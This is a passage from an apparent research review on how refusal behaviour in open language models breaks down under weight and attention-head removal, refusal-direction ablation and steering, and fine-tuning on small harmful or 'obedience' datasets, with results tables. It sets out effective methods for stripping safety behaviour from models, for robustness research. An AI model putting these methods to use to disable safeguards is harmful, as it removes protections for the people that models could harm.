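They therefore scored the weights separately for safety, using refusals of harmful requests, and for utility, using answers to ordinary instructions. Removing the weights that were important for safety but not for utility, less than 3% of all weights, raised the harmful-response rate to nearly 100% while accuracy stayed above 50%. An accuracy of 50% is still a considerable loss for some of these models, because it leaves only about 60% of their original margin over guessing.

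The same approach gave a clearer result with ranks. A weight matrix is a sum of simple matrices, each of which detects one pattern in the input and writes one pattern to the output. The number of these simple matrices is the rank, which was at most 4,096 in this experiment. Removing fewer than 100 ranks, or about 2.5%, was enough to make the model answer most harmful requests. In one case, the model answered 71% of harmful requests in normal use and still had an accuracy of 58%.

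Refusals failed with less damage when the researchers also attacked the model. Removing less than 1% of the weights left it open to adversarial suffixes (strings of text optimized to defeat refusals) and to manipulation of how it samples its answers, while accuracy stayed above 53%. An attack probably removes part of a request's refusal margin, so less damage can remove the rest.

Wei and colleagues also tested removing the attention heads whose activity best distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. They trained a simple classifier on each head's activity, and for more than half of the heads, it told the two apart with over 95% accuracy. But removing the best-scoring heads reduced refusals less than removing the separated weights did, when both removals left the model equally accurate on ordinary tasks. Refusal seems to depend on a much smaller part of the model than information about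 harm, which seems to be available throughout.

### Random removal and the least relevant weights

The study's random control comes from a second experiment, in which Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the lowest safety scores. Removing 10% of the weights at random reduced accuracy to below 50% and noticeably weakened safety. Removing the lowest-scoring weights had little effect on accuracy and made the model slightly more resistant to both kinds of attack.

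Wei and colleagues infer that some of these weights undermine safety. A simpler explanation for the suffix-attack results is that the suffixes, which the researchers optimized on the intact model, may not transfer to an altered one. Peng and colleagues similarly found that slight noise made models more resistant to existing jailbreaks. Poor transfer does not explain the results for attacks on sampling, which use no such suffix.

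Some attention heads in reasoning models also appear to suppress refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that weakening 3% of these heads brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. If a model contains some components that promote refusal and others that suppress it, damage can make refusal more or less likely, and a score that measures only the size of a component's effect may not distinguish the two kinds.

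### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

So few components may matter because refusal is simple to learn. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) observe that a model able to carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge and reasoning it needs. They propose that safety training only has to teach the model to choose between fulfilling the request and refusing it, and to give it a few standard forms of refusal. This amounts to a yes-or-no classification followed by a choice among stock replies, which a small number of components could handle.

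To test the first part, Li and Kim compared a model's internal state after a harmful request with its state after the same request plus the opening words of a refusal or of a compliant answer. The state after the request alone was closer to the refusal state in safety-trained models and closer to the compliant state in models without safety training. They call this evidence necessary but not sufficient, because safety training may also make subtler changes.

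In the second part, they divided each model's neurons and input channels into four groups: units that matter only for safety, only for utility, for both, or for neither. They then removed one group at a time. The table gives average accuracy on the six tasks that Wei and colleagues used and the harmful-response rate with and without a system prompt.

| Model and units removed | Share of units | Accuracy | Harmful, with system prompt | Harmful, without |
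|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, none | 0% | 58.3% | 3% | 18% |
| Llama 2 7B, safety only | 1.3% | 56.9% | 19% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B, utility only | 13.3% | 42.7% | 23% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B, neither | 14.8% | 55.5% | 6% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 0% | 61.2% | 2% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B, safety only | 1.4% | 57.6% | 80% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B, utility only | 6.8% | 44.4% | 16% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B, neither | 6.6% | 60.8% | 1% | 24% |

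Removing the safety-only units harmed refusals far more than removing about five or ten times as many redundant ones. This comparison is weaker than a random control, since Li and Kim chose the redundant units because they were unimportant.

Without a system prompt, the lesioned Llama 2 answered 84% of harmful requests, but with one it still refused 81%. Its remaining components could evidently produce refusals when prompted to. Llama 3 lacked this backup and answered 80% even with a system prompt.

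The 1.3% figure is also less exact than it looks, because Li and Kim tried various cutoffs and kept those that best separated the two kinds of performance. About 71% of the units in Llama 2 fell into the group that serves both safety and utility, so Li and Kim write that safety relies on the small group but is not "constructed by" it. Their results support the idea that a small set of units is necessary for reliable refusal, but do not show that it is sufficient.

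### Damage curves for attention heads

Most of these experiments report a few chosen lesions, not a full damage curve. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, measured how refusals fail as a model loses more attention heads. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 7B and Qwen2 7B on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They scored each head by how strongly its output aligned with the refusal direction, then removed up to 200 of the highest-scoring heads. Qwen2 has 784 heads and the others have 1,024, so the largest lesions removed about a quarter of Qwen2's heads and a fifth of the others'.

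The harmful-response rate rose substantially in these models after they lost a moderate number of heads. In the sample answers, Qwen wrote a fluent reply to a harmful request after losing 20 heads, Llama 2 and Qwen2 after losing 40, and Llama 3 after losing 50. These were only about 2 to 5% of each model's heads. After the models lost around 200 heads, their answers became very short or incoherent, so the curves stop there.

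As Qwen lost more attention heads, it increasingly apologized and said it was not sure what the user meant. No answers took this form when Qwen was intact or had lost 50 heads, but 4% did at 100 heads, 36% at 150 and 46% at 200. When asked for a tutorial on hacking government databases, the model began to comply after losing 50 or 100 heads, but asked for clarification after losing 150 or 200. Huang and colleagues attribute this apparent recovery of refusals to confusion, not to a return of safe behavior. Either would lower the harmful-response rate, so researchers need a separate label for evasive answers to tell them apart.

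Zhou, Yu and colleagues saw a smaller reversal in Llama 2. On one set of requests, the harmful-response rate rose by 63 percentage points with one head disabled and by 72 with three, but by only 66 with five. They counted nonsense as harmless, and disabling more heads produced more of it.

The curves from Huang and colleagues are limited evidence of concentration. The researchers report no control with randomly chosen heads, and the curves do not show capability. With only 50 requests, the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points either way. They also ranked the heads again for every request, so the point at 50 heads combines answers from up to 50 different models, each missing the heads that scored highest for a particular request. These sets overlap, since a few heads in Llama 2 ranked among the top 50 for every request, but a single model missing one fixed set of 50 heads might give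 a different result.

Other studies provide part of the missing comparison with random heads. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that removing heads linked to refusal weakened a refusal signal in the model's activations more than removing random heads did. Zhou, Yu and colleagues disabled each of Llama 2's 1,024 heads in turn and found that most had a negligible effect on refusals. The effect of removing a single head therefore depends on which head it is, but this result does not show what removing 50 random heads would do.

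### Why studies of heads disagree

In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) removed up to 20 of their top-ranked attention heads from each of three models, and the models still refused almost as often as before.

The disagreement may come largely from how the researchers ranked the heads. Srivastava and Panda chose the heads that attended most to the system prompt, averaged over many requests, but a head can attend strongly to the system prompt without being needed for refusal. Huang and colleagues used no system prompt, and their intact models still refused. They scored heads by their output along the refusal direction, which measures each head's contribution to refusal more directly.

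Methods also differ in whether the ranking is fixed or redone for each request, and in how they disable a head. Zhou, Yu and colleagues varied both in Llama 2 7B. They either shrank the head's output to almost nothing or flattened its attention, so that it still produced an output but drew equally on all the preceding text. The table gives the average rise in the harmful-response rate, in percentage points, over lesions of one to five heads on two sets of requests.

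| Ranking | Change to the heads | Malicious Instruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for all requests | Attention flattened | +68 | +63 |
| Fixed for all requests | Output shrunk | +2 | 0 |
| Redone for each request | Attention flattened | +46 | +50 |
| Redone for each request | Output shrunk | +22 | +30 |

Srivastava and Panda used a fixed ranking and set the heads' outputs to zero, which is closest to the second row. Huang and colleagues redid the ranking for each request and also removed the outputs, as in the fourth row. The same model can therefore produce either the null result or a substantial loss of refusals, depending on the method. These matches are inexact because all three studies scored heads differently, and Zhou, Yu and colleagues also used different scores for the fixed and repeated rankings.

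The table also affects how to interpret a result from Zhou, Yu and colleagues, who report that disabling one attention head, about 0.006% of the model's weights, raised Llama 2's average harmful-response rate from 4% to 64%. They chose the head separately for each request and flattened its attention, so it still sends a signal to later layers, but that signal is wrong. The result shows that refusal is sensitive to misleading output from one head, but not that the model needs that head to refuse. The rest of the model may compensate better for a missing signal than for a wrong one.

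The location of the important heads also varies with the method. Huang and colleagues found them mainly in the middle and upper layers, while *When Thinking Backfires* found the most influential ones in the lower layers. Zhou, Yu and colleagues ranked the heads in Llama 2 with two methods, and the two top-ten lists hardly overlapped. Refusal could require both heads that detect a harmful request early on and heads that later help produce the refusal, and each scoring method may favor one kind.

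Models probably also differ in how much their safety depends on a few heads. Disabling one head raised the harmful-response rate by 60 percentage points in Llama 2 but by only 28 in Vicuna, which started from a much higher rate. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions that a model cannot answer. In three models, a fairly small set of heads accounted for most of the refusal signal, but the signal was more spread out in a version of Gemma.

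### Can safe behavior be separated from capability?

Wei and colleagues found components that matter much more for safety than for other tasks, and so did Li and Kim. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a separation in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one. They identified the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most. If these directions were specific to safety, later training on harmful examples should act mainly through them, and training on mathematics should not.

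When the researchers kept only the part of each later change along these directions, harmful training made the models more harmful than when they kept only the part along random directions, and mathematics training improved mathematics more. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect. The researchers then trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples and removed the part of the change along the same directions. This reduced both harmfulness and the gain in mathematics, and they found no way to remove one without the other.

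They also compared the main directions of different kinds of training. In the models with general alignment training, the largest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics training, even though safety training and harmful training affect the same behavior in opposite ways. The activations showed a similar pattern, since those for two sets of harmful prompts did not always have more in common with each other than with those for mathematics problems.

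These results conflict less with the lesion studies than they seem to. Wei and colleagues also found that the most important weights for safety were essential to general ability, and most of Li and Kim's units served both. The lesion studies separated safety from general ability only after excluding the weights and units that served both. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether the largest changes from safety training are specific to safety, but a small set of specialized weights could exist without accounting for most of those changes. Their conclusion is also limited to linear subspaces, which are sets of directions that combine by addition.

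*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that safety can be separated from general capability. Most earlier methods score components individually, which can miss groups that matter only in combination. Yu and colleagues used optimization to search for a whole set at once in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Removing the set they found, 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons, raised the harmful-response rate from 0.8% to 96.9% and preserved 92.1% of general capability. This method resembles searching for a worst-case direction. The result shows that a small lesion can remove refusals and leave other abilities mostly intact, but other sets of the same size might have the same effect.

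If a model's safety depends on one region, different sets of harmful requests should all lead to it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* for four published methods, using ten sets of requests for each. They measured overlap as the number of components found in all ten regions divided by the number found in at least one, so identical regions would score 1. For three of the methods, most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72. After the researchers excluded components that also mattered for ordinary tasks, the scores fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 in most cases. They could not reproduce the published result for the fourth method, which looks for whole layers.

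Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable region. But a ten-way overlap is a strict measure. If ten regions of equal size shared 80% of their components and the rest were unique to each, the score would be only 0.29. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would score practically zero. The low scores are therefore compatible with a sizable common core plus components that vary with the requests. The requests clearly matter. In one test on Llama 3 8B, adding a tenth set of requests similar to the other nine lowered the overlap by 3.3%, while adding one from a different source lowered it by 23.7%.

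A practical test of separation is to protect the identified components and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Wei and colleagues froze safety-critical weights in Llama 2 7B, so that further training could not change them, and then trained the model on harmless examples. After training on 50 examples, the harmful-response rate reached 91%, both when no weights were frozen and when nearly half were. They suggest that training can create new pathways around the original mechanism.

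Li and Kim had more success. They froze their safety-only units and the most important 6% of the shared ones, then trained on a public set of instructions. In Llama 2, the harmful-response rate on AdvBench rose to 3.7%, compared with 11.9% without freezing. In Llama 3, where they froze units in only the first 12 layers, the rate still rose to 51%, compared with 61% without freezing. The two studies are hard to compare because, even with nothing frozen, the same Llama 2 model lost most of its refusals in one training setup and few in the other. Freezing may slow the loss of refusals when training weakens them only mildly, but it may not stop a larger loss.

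## Steering and removing directions in the activations

Attention heads and neurons write to the residual stream, so researchers can also interfere with refusal there, without choosing which components to disable. They look for a direction in the activations that refusal depends on, then shift the activations along it or remove it. In many open models, removing a single direction stops most refusals. Later studies have found several directions with this effect and some evidence of backups.

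### A direction in two dimensions

The numbers in an activation give it a position in space, just as two numbers give a position on a map. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers at each token position, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the average activation is (10, 5) for harmful requests and (7, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, *r* = (0.6, 0.8).

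The amount of *r* in an activation *x* is *x* · *r*, which here is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. This score is 10 for the harmful request and 5 for the harmless one. Suppose the model refuses whenever the score is above 7.

Activation steering adds a multiple of the direction:

*x*′ = *x* + α*r*

Researchers can vary the strength α in small steps. At α = −1, the harmful request moves to (9.4, 4.2), which scores 9, and the model still refuses. At α = −4, it moves to (7.6, 1.8), which scores 6, and the model answers. The model would answer a harmful request that began with a score of 8 once α fell below −1. Steering the other way, with α above 2, would make the model refuse the harmless request.

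Projecting the direction out removes however much of it is present:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

Both requests then move to (4, −3), which scores 0, though in a real model they would still differ in thousands of other dimensions. Projection has no adjustable strength, so it only allows a comparison between the model with the direction intact and with it removed. It also does more than make a harmful request look harmless, since the harmless request in this example scored 5, not 0.

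### The single-direction account

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested this on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. As in the example, they used the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests as the direction. The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Projecting the direction out of the activations throughout the model removed most refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. With it added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

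Removing the refusal direction left the models' other abilities nearly intact. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a general knowledge test without the direction and 79.9% with it. On grade-school mathematics, it scored 90.8% without the direction and 91.2% with it. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell consistently, by 2.3 points in Llama 3 70B. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Random noise and heavy pruning rarely reduce refusal with so little loss of capability.

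However, the results depended heavily on the system prompt in one family of models. The table gives harmful-response rates on HarmBench.

| Model | Intact, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
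| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With its usual system prompt, Llama 2 70B still gave almost no harmful answers after the direction was removed. The system prompt gave similar protection when Li and Kim removed safety-only units from Llama 2 7B. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of Llama 2's prompt did not fully explain the difference from Qwen. The direction was therefore a single point of failure in Qwen, but in Llama 2 only without the system prompt.

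Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof because they relied on rules of thumb to find the direction. They also caution that the "refusal direction" might represent a concept such as harm or danger instead of refusal itself.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of by comparing average activations. They looked for directions whose removal makes a model answer harmful requests but leaves its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and whose addition makes it refuse. The directions they found did less unintended damage, with a loss on TruthfulQA 40% smaller on average.

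They then looked for cones of such directions. In a cone spanned by two perpendicular directions *b*₁ and *b*₂, every combination with no negative weights, such as *b*₁ + 3*b*₂, also controls refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. To check each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and removed each one separately. More of the sampled directions worked poorly in cones with more dimensions, though this effect was weaker in larger Qwen models.

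A cone contains infinitely many refusal directions, and removing just one can disable refusal. A cone therefore gives an attacker more ways to succeed and does not provide the model with infinitely many backups.

Perpendicular directions can still affect one another, because a layer can turn a change along one direction into a change along another. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed either the direction found from averages or a direction perpendicular to it, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing either direction leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer.

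### Single point of failure or several backups?

If refusal depends on one direction, removing it should end refusal, and removing an independent direction should have no effect. If several directions can each sustain refusal alone, removing them should have no effect until the last is gone, when refusal should collapse. If the model instead adds up signals from several directions, each removal should end some refusals, those with the smallest margins.

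The experiments with independent directions fit the last account best. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that were independent of one another and of the direction from averages. Removing any one of them produced far more harmful answers than removing a random direction, though the directions found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, the harmful-response rate rose as they removed more directions together. Removing four or more raised it above the rate from removing the direction from averages, but each further removal added less. Refusal therefore depends on more than one direction, but losing one still does substantial damage.

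The search is biased toward this result. It looks for directions whose removal makes the model comply. If two directions fully backed each other up, removing either one alone would change nothing, so the search would miss both.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found hidden backups for refusal using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active on any input. For 861 harmful requests, they searched for sets of features whose removal made Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 2B comply. Many of the features in these sets were inactive on the request before anything was removed. Removing the full sets produced successful jailbreaks on about 600 requests in Llama and about 280 in Gemma, but removing only the active features reduced these numbers to 372 and 103. The inactive features had apparently switched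 on to replace the missing ones. Prakash and colleagues call this a hydra effect, after *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which described a similar self-repair in how language models recall facts.

Removing a single direction can succeed even if, as this evidence suggests, the model has backup features. Projection acts at every layer, so if the backups write along the same direction as the features they replace, projection removes their output too. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate mechanisms.

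Reasoning models may have another partial backup in the text they write before answering. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested 100 harmful requests that such models refused. Steering the activations worked less well when the original reasoning text was kept than when the steered model rewrote it. Inserting the compliant reasoning into an unsteered model also affected whether it refused. Refusal therefore depends on both the activations and the written reasoning, but steering during the reasoning can corrupt both.

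### Different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as missing information or a request for something they cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests covering several of these reasons. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Adding nearly any of them at high strength made three models refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. The main difference between the directions was how the models worded their refusals.

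Removing the directions gave more varied results. The table shows the share of refused requests that each model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety requests | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The low figures in the first row suggest that refusal survives the loss of one direction, but the high figures in the last row show that one well-chosen direction still accounts for most refusal behavior. A direction calculated from many kinds of requests probably captures what they have in common. Arditi and colleagues also combined harmful requests from four collections, which may help explain why their direction worked so broadly.

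Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of safety requests but left 30% to 50% of refusals of other kinds of requests. This result and the table's first row can both be right only if few of the requests behind the table were ordinary safety requests. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) supports the distinction between safety refusals and other refusals. It found that one direction was enough to suppress safety refusals, even when the prompt instructed the model to refuse unsafe requests, but five dimensions were not enough to control refusals in general.

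### Recognizing harm and refusing

Removing one direction might stop a model from recognizing harm, or it might only stop the model from refusing when it does. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' judgment of whether a request was harmful. As *Minionese* (2026) explains, the researchers read the harmfulness direction from activations at the text of the user's instruction and the refusal direction from activations just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

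*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise found separate features for harm and refusal, and evidence that the harm features influence refusal. This suggests that the model first detects harm and then refuses. Losing either step can stop the refusal, so the two steps do not back each other up. If only the refusal step fails, the remaining harm signal would not prevent a harmful answer by itself, although a separate monitor might be able to read the signal and block the answer. This two-step process also fits Wei and colleagues' finding that information about harm is available in many attention heads, although refusal depends on a much smaller part of the model.

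### Damage curves for steering strength

Steering can weaken refusal even in directions not chosen for that purpose. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random vectors to the activations at one layer. Unlike random activation noise, the added vector was the same at every token. They tried six vector lengths, from 0.75 to 2 times the average length of the activations at that layer.

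The first test tried 1,000 random directions on a single request for a bomb-making tutorial. Falcon3-7B complied most often at a strength of 1, when 4% of the directions worked. Llama 3 8B reached 8%, but only at a strength of 2. Steering Llama 3 8B had the most effect in the middle layers, peaking at layer 15, and much less in later layers. Across 100 harmful requests, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers for 17% of the combinations of request and direction at a strength of 2, and Qwen2.5-7B for 10% at a strength of 1.5.

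These rates may be too high. The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* gave a range of 2% to 27% for random directions, but the later conference version gives 1% to 13%. The conference version also describes features for harmless concepts as about as dangerous as random directions, while the first version had found them slightly more dangerous.

Stronger steering does not always lead to more harmful answers, because it also makes the text less coherent. A harmful answer requires the model both to comply and to make sense. If the two are independent,

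harmful-response rate = (1 − *R*) × *C*

where *R* is the chance of refusal and *C* the chance of a coherent answer. With *R* at 50% and *C* at 80%, the rate is 40%. If stronger steering lowers *R* to 10% and *C* to 20%, the rate falls to 18%, although the model now refuses far less often. Korznikov and colleagues instructed their judge to count incoherent answers as safe, so the decline in Falcon3-7B beyond a strength of 1 is not evidence that its refusals recovered.

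Steering for other traits follows a similar pattern. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the steering coefficient from 1 to 20 and found that the intended trait usually peaked at low to moderate values and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steeply throughout and approached zero at the highest values.

Refusal can also rebound as steering grows stronger. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) steered models toward concepts that suppress refusal, at 18 strengths, and measured average refusal scores on 200 harmful requests. For some concepts, the score fell, then leveled off or rose at higher strengths. This happened more often in Llama and Ministral models than in Qwen. Strong steering may cause this by pushing the activations outside their normal range. A curve that falls and then rises can cross the halfway level more than once, so a single half-dose may not describe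 it.

Steering strength also needs to be measured relative to the size of the activations. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that a model with 2 billion weights had activations about 2.5 times as large at layer 24 as at layer 22. It attributes a sudden loss of coherence at layer 24 to steering coefficients that effectively applied 2.5 times as much force there. A collapse in a curve plotted against the raw coefficient can therefore come partly from the choice of scale.

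Korznikov and colleagues used deterministic decoding, so their smooth averages consist of many separate switches from refusal to compliance. A direction that defeated refusal on one request was often barely more likely than any other to defeat it on a request from a different category. In the first version of the study, the most harmful feature, which represented "brand identity", defeated refusal on 49 of 100 requests. An operator who steers a model in one direction may find that it reliably answers certain harmful requests and still refuses the rest, so a test with only a few requests could miss the problem. These results do not show whether the probability of refusal on each request falls gradually before the model switches to compliance.

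### Side effects of steering for other purposes

Developers may steer a model to change its tone or make it follow formatting instructions, without intending to affect safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion weights toward traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the harmful-response rate by less than 15 percentage points. When the researchers added simple jailbreak wording, such as an instruction not to apologize, steering raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50.

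Overlap with the refusal direction explained most of these effects. Li and colleagues compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with how fast the harmful-response rate changed as steering grew stronger. For one type of jailbreak, the similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation in this rate of change between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest. The models became less safe when steered with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and safer with vectors that pointed along it. Removing the overlapping part from a vector reduced its effect on safety.

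*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports a similar correction. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering vectors for sycophancy, short-sighted choices and even conciseness raised the rate of harmful responses. Removing one direction from each vector reduced this increase and preserved the intended effect. Removing more directions from the conciseness vector did not improve safety further.

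The harm from random directions is hard to explain by their overlap with the refusal direction. With 4,096 dimensions, a random vector at a strength of 2 would typically move an activation along the refusal direction by only about 3% of the activation's usual length. Random steering may disrupt the computations that produce refusal in some other way. However, when Korznikov and colleagues averaged random directions that had each overcome refusal on one request, the averaged direction overcame refusal on many more requests in most models. In Falcon3-7B, the harmful-response rate rose from 5.7% with random directions to 63.4% with the averaged one. The successful directions must therefore have had something in common, even though each affected only certain requests.

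Steering can also reduce a model's refusal margins without producing many harmful answers on its own. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used only harmless examples to build vectors that made Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B more compliant or better at producing JSON, a structured data format. Steering cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% and raised its share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%. But automated jailbreak programs succeeded much more often against the steered models, in some cases on nearly 99% of requests.

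Xiong and colleagues trace the effect to the first few tokens of a reply, where steering makes the usual opening of a refusal less likely. If a request has a refusal margin of 4 and steering lowers it to 1, the model still refuses the plain request, but a jailbreak that lowers the margin by 2 now succeeds where it would have failed before. A steered model can therefore pass a test of plain harmful requests even though it has lost most of its protection against jailbreaks.

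## Loss of safe behavior during further training

Further training can remove most of a model's refusals within a few updates to its weights, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. It is harder to tell whether the loss is gradual or sudden, partly because many researchers test a model only before and after training.

### Ten examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could train by uploading data to OpenAI. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the table counts only answers that scored 5 as harmful. The harmful rates before fine-tuning differ because each dataset had its own system prompt.

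| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8%, 87.0% | 0.3%, 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
| 10 "obedience" examples | 0%, 87.3% | 0%, 68.2% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |

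Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and training Llama 2 on them took only five weight updates. The obedience examples contained no harmful content and passed OpenAI's moderation filter. They taught the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and to begin its answers by agreeing.

Qi and colleagues also tested the obedience training at several lengths, which gives a rough damage curve. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 7.3% of harmful requests after three epochs (passes through the data), 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* cites this work among reports of models that stay stable for several steps and then fail quickly, and the GPT-3.5 run is the closest match to that pattern. But its curve is S-shaped, with no cliff. The half-dose is about five epochs, and the steepness is about 1.1 just below it and 0.4 just above,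 compared with 0.5 for a straight decline. Llama 2 had no stable stretch at the tested lengths, and already answered 54.2% of the requests after three epochs, which were also its first three updates.

### Examples, updates and the size of each update

The number of training examples is a poor measure of how much further training changes a model. The number of updates is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size (the number of examples processed before each update). The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Qi and colleagues found that, with the same Alpaca data, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm to safe behavior. More epochs did not always do more harm, perhaps because an overtrained model gives poorer answers to everything, including harmful requests.

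The loss of safe behavior also depends on which weights the training can change. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights, trains two small matrices for each large weight matrix, and adds their product to it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compared the two methods on 100 to 5,000 Alpaca examples. In the table, "knowledge" means accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

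| Model and training | Harmful: intact, 100 examples, 5,000 examples | Knowledge: intact, 100 examples, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 6.2%, 75.4%, 71.2% | 68.6%, 55.0%, 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2%, 2.4%, 44.8% | 68.6%, 68.2%, 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full | 7.3%, 63.6%, 57.9% | 74.3%, 69.7%, 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3%, 4.5%, 9.1% | 74.3%, 74.2%, 71.7% |

The whole decline under full fine-tuning took place before the first measurement, at 100 examples, so it is unknown whether the decline was sudden, as it appears, or gradual, as it appears to be under LoRA. With a batch size of 20 and five epochs, 100 examples amount to 25 updates, five times as many as Llama 2 needed to lose half of its refusals on harmful data.

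The researchers describe the loss of general ability after 100 examples as mild. After a correction for guessing, Qwen2.5 lost 9% of its knowledge score, but Llama 3.1 lost 31%, so Qwen2.5 provides better evidence for a selective loss of safe behavior. After 5,000 examples, Llama 3.1 scored barely above chance, and many of its harmful answers may have been useless.

A perfect score on a refusal test did not mean that a model would stay safe after further training. The researchers gave one copy of Llama 3.1 extra safety training on 256 examples, which lowered its harmful-response rate from 6.2% to zero. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, this copy answered 85.7% of harmful requests, more than the version without the extra safety training. A copy trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples still answered 59.6%.

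### What training leaves behind

Refusals can return as quickly as they disappear. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, after training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the harmful-response rate back to zero. After training on 5,000, 50 were enough. In the copy with the most safety training, starting the reply with "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights, so the model evidently still had much of what it needed to refuse.

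To find out what had changed, the researchers converted the activations after each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing words still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying words grew earlier and ended up stronger. This fits the evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately, and suggests that training on harmless data mainly changes which response the model gives.

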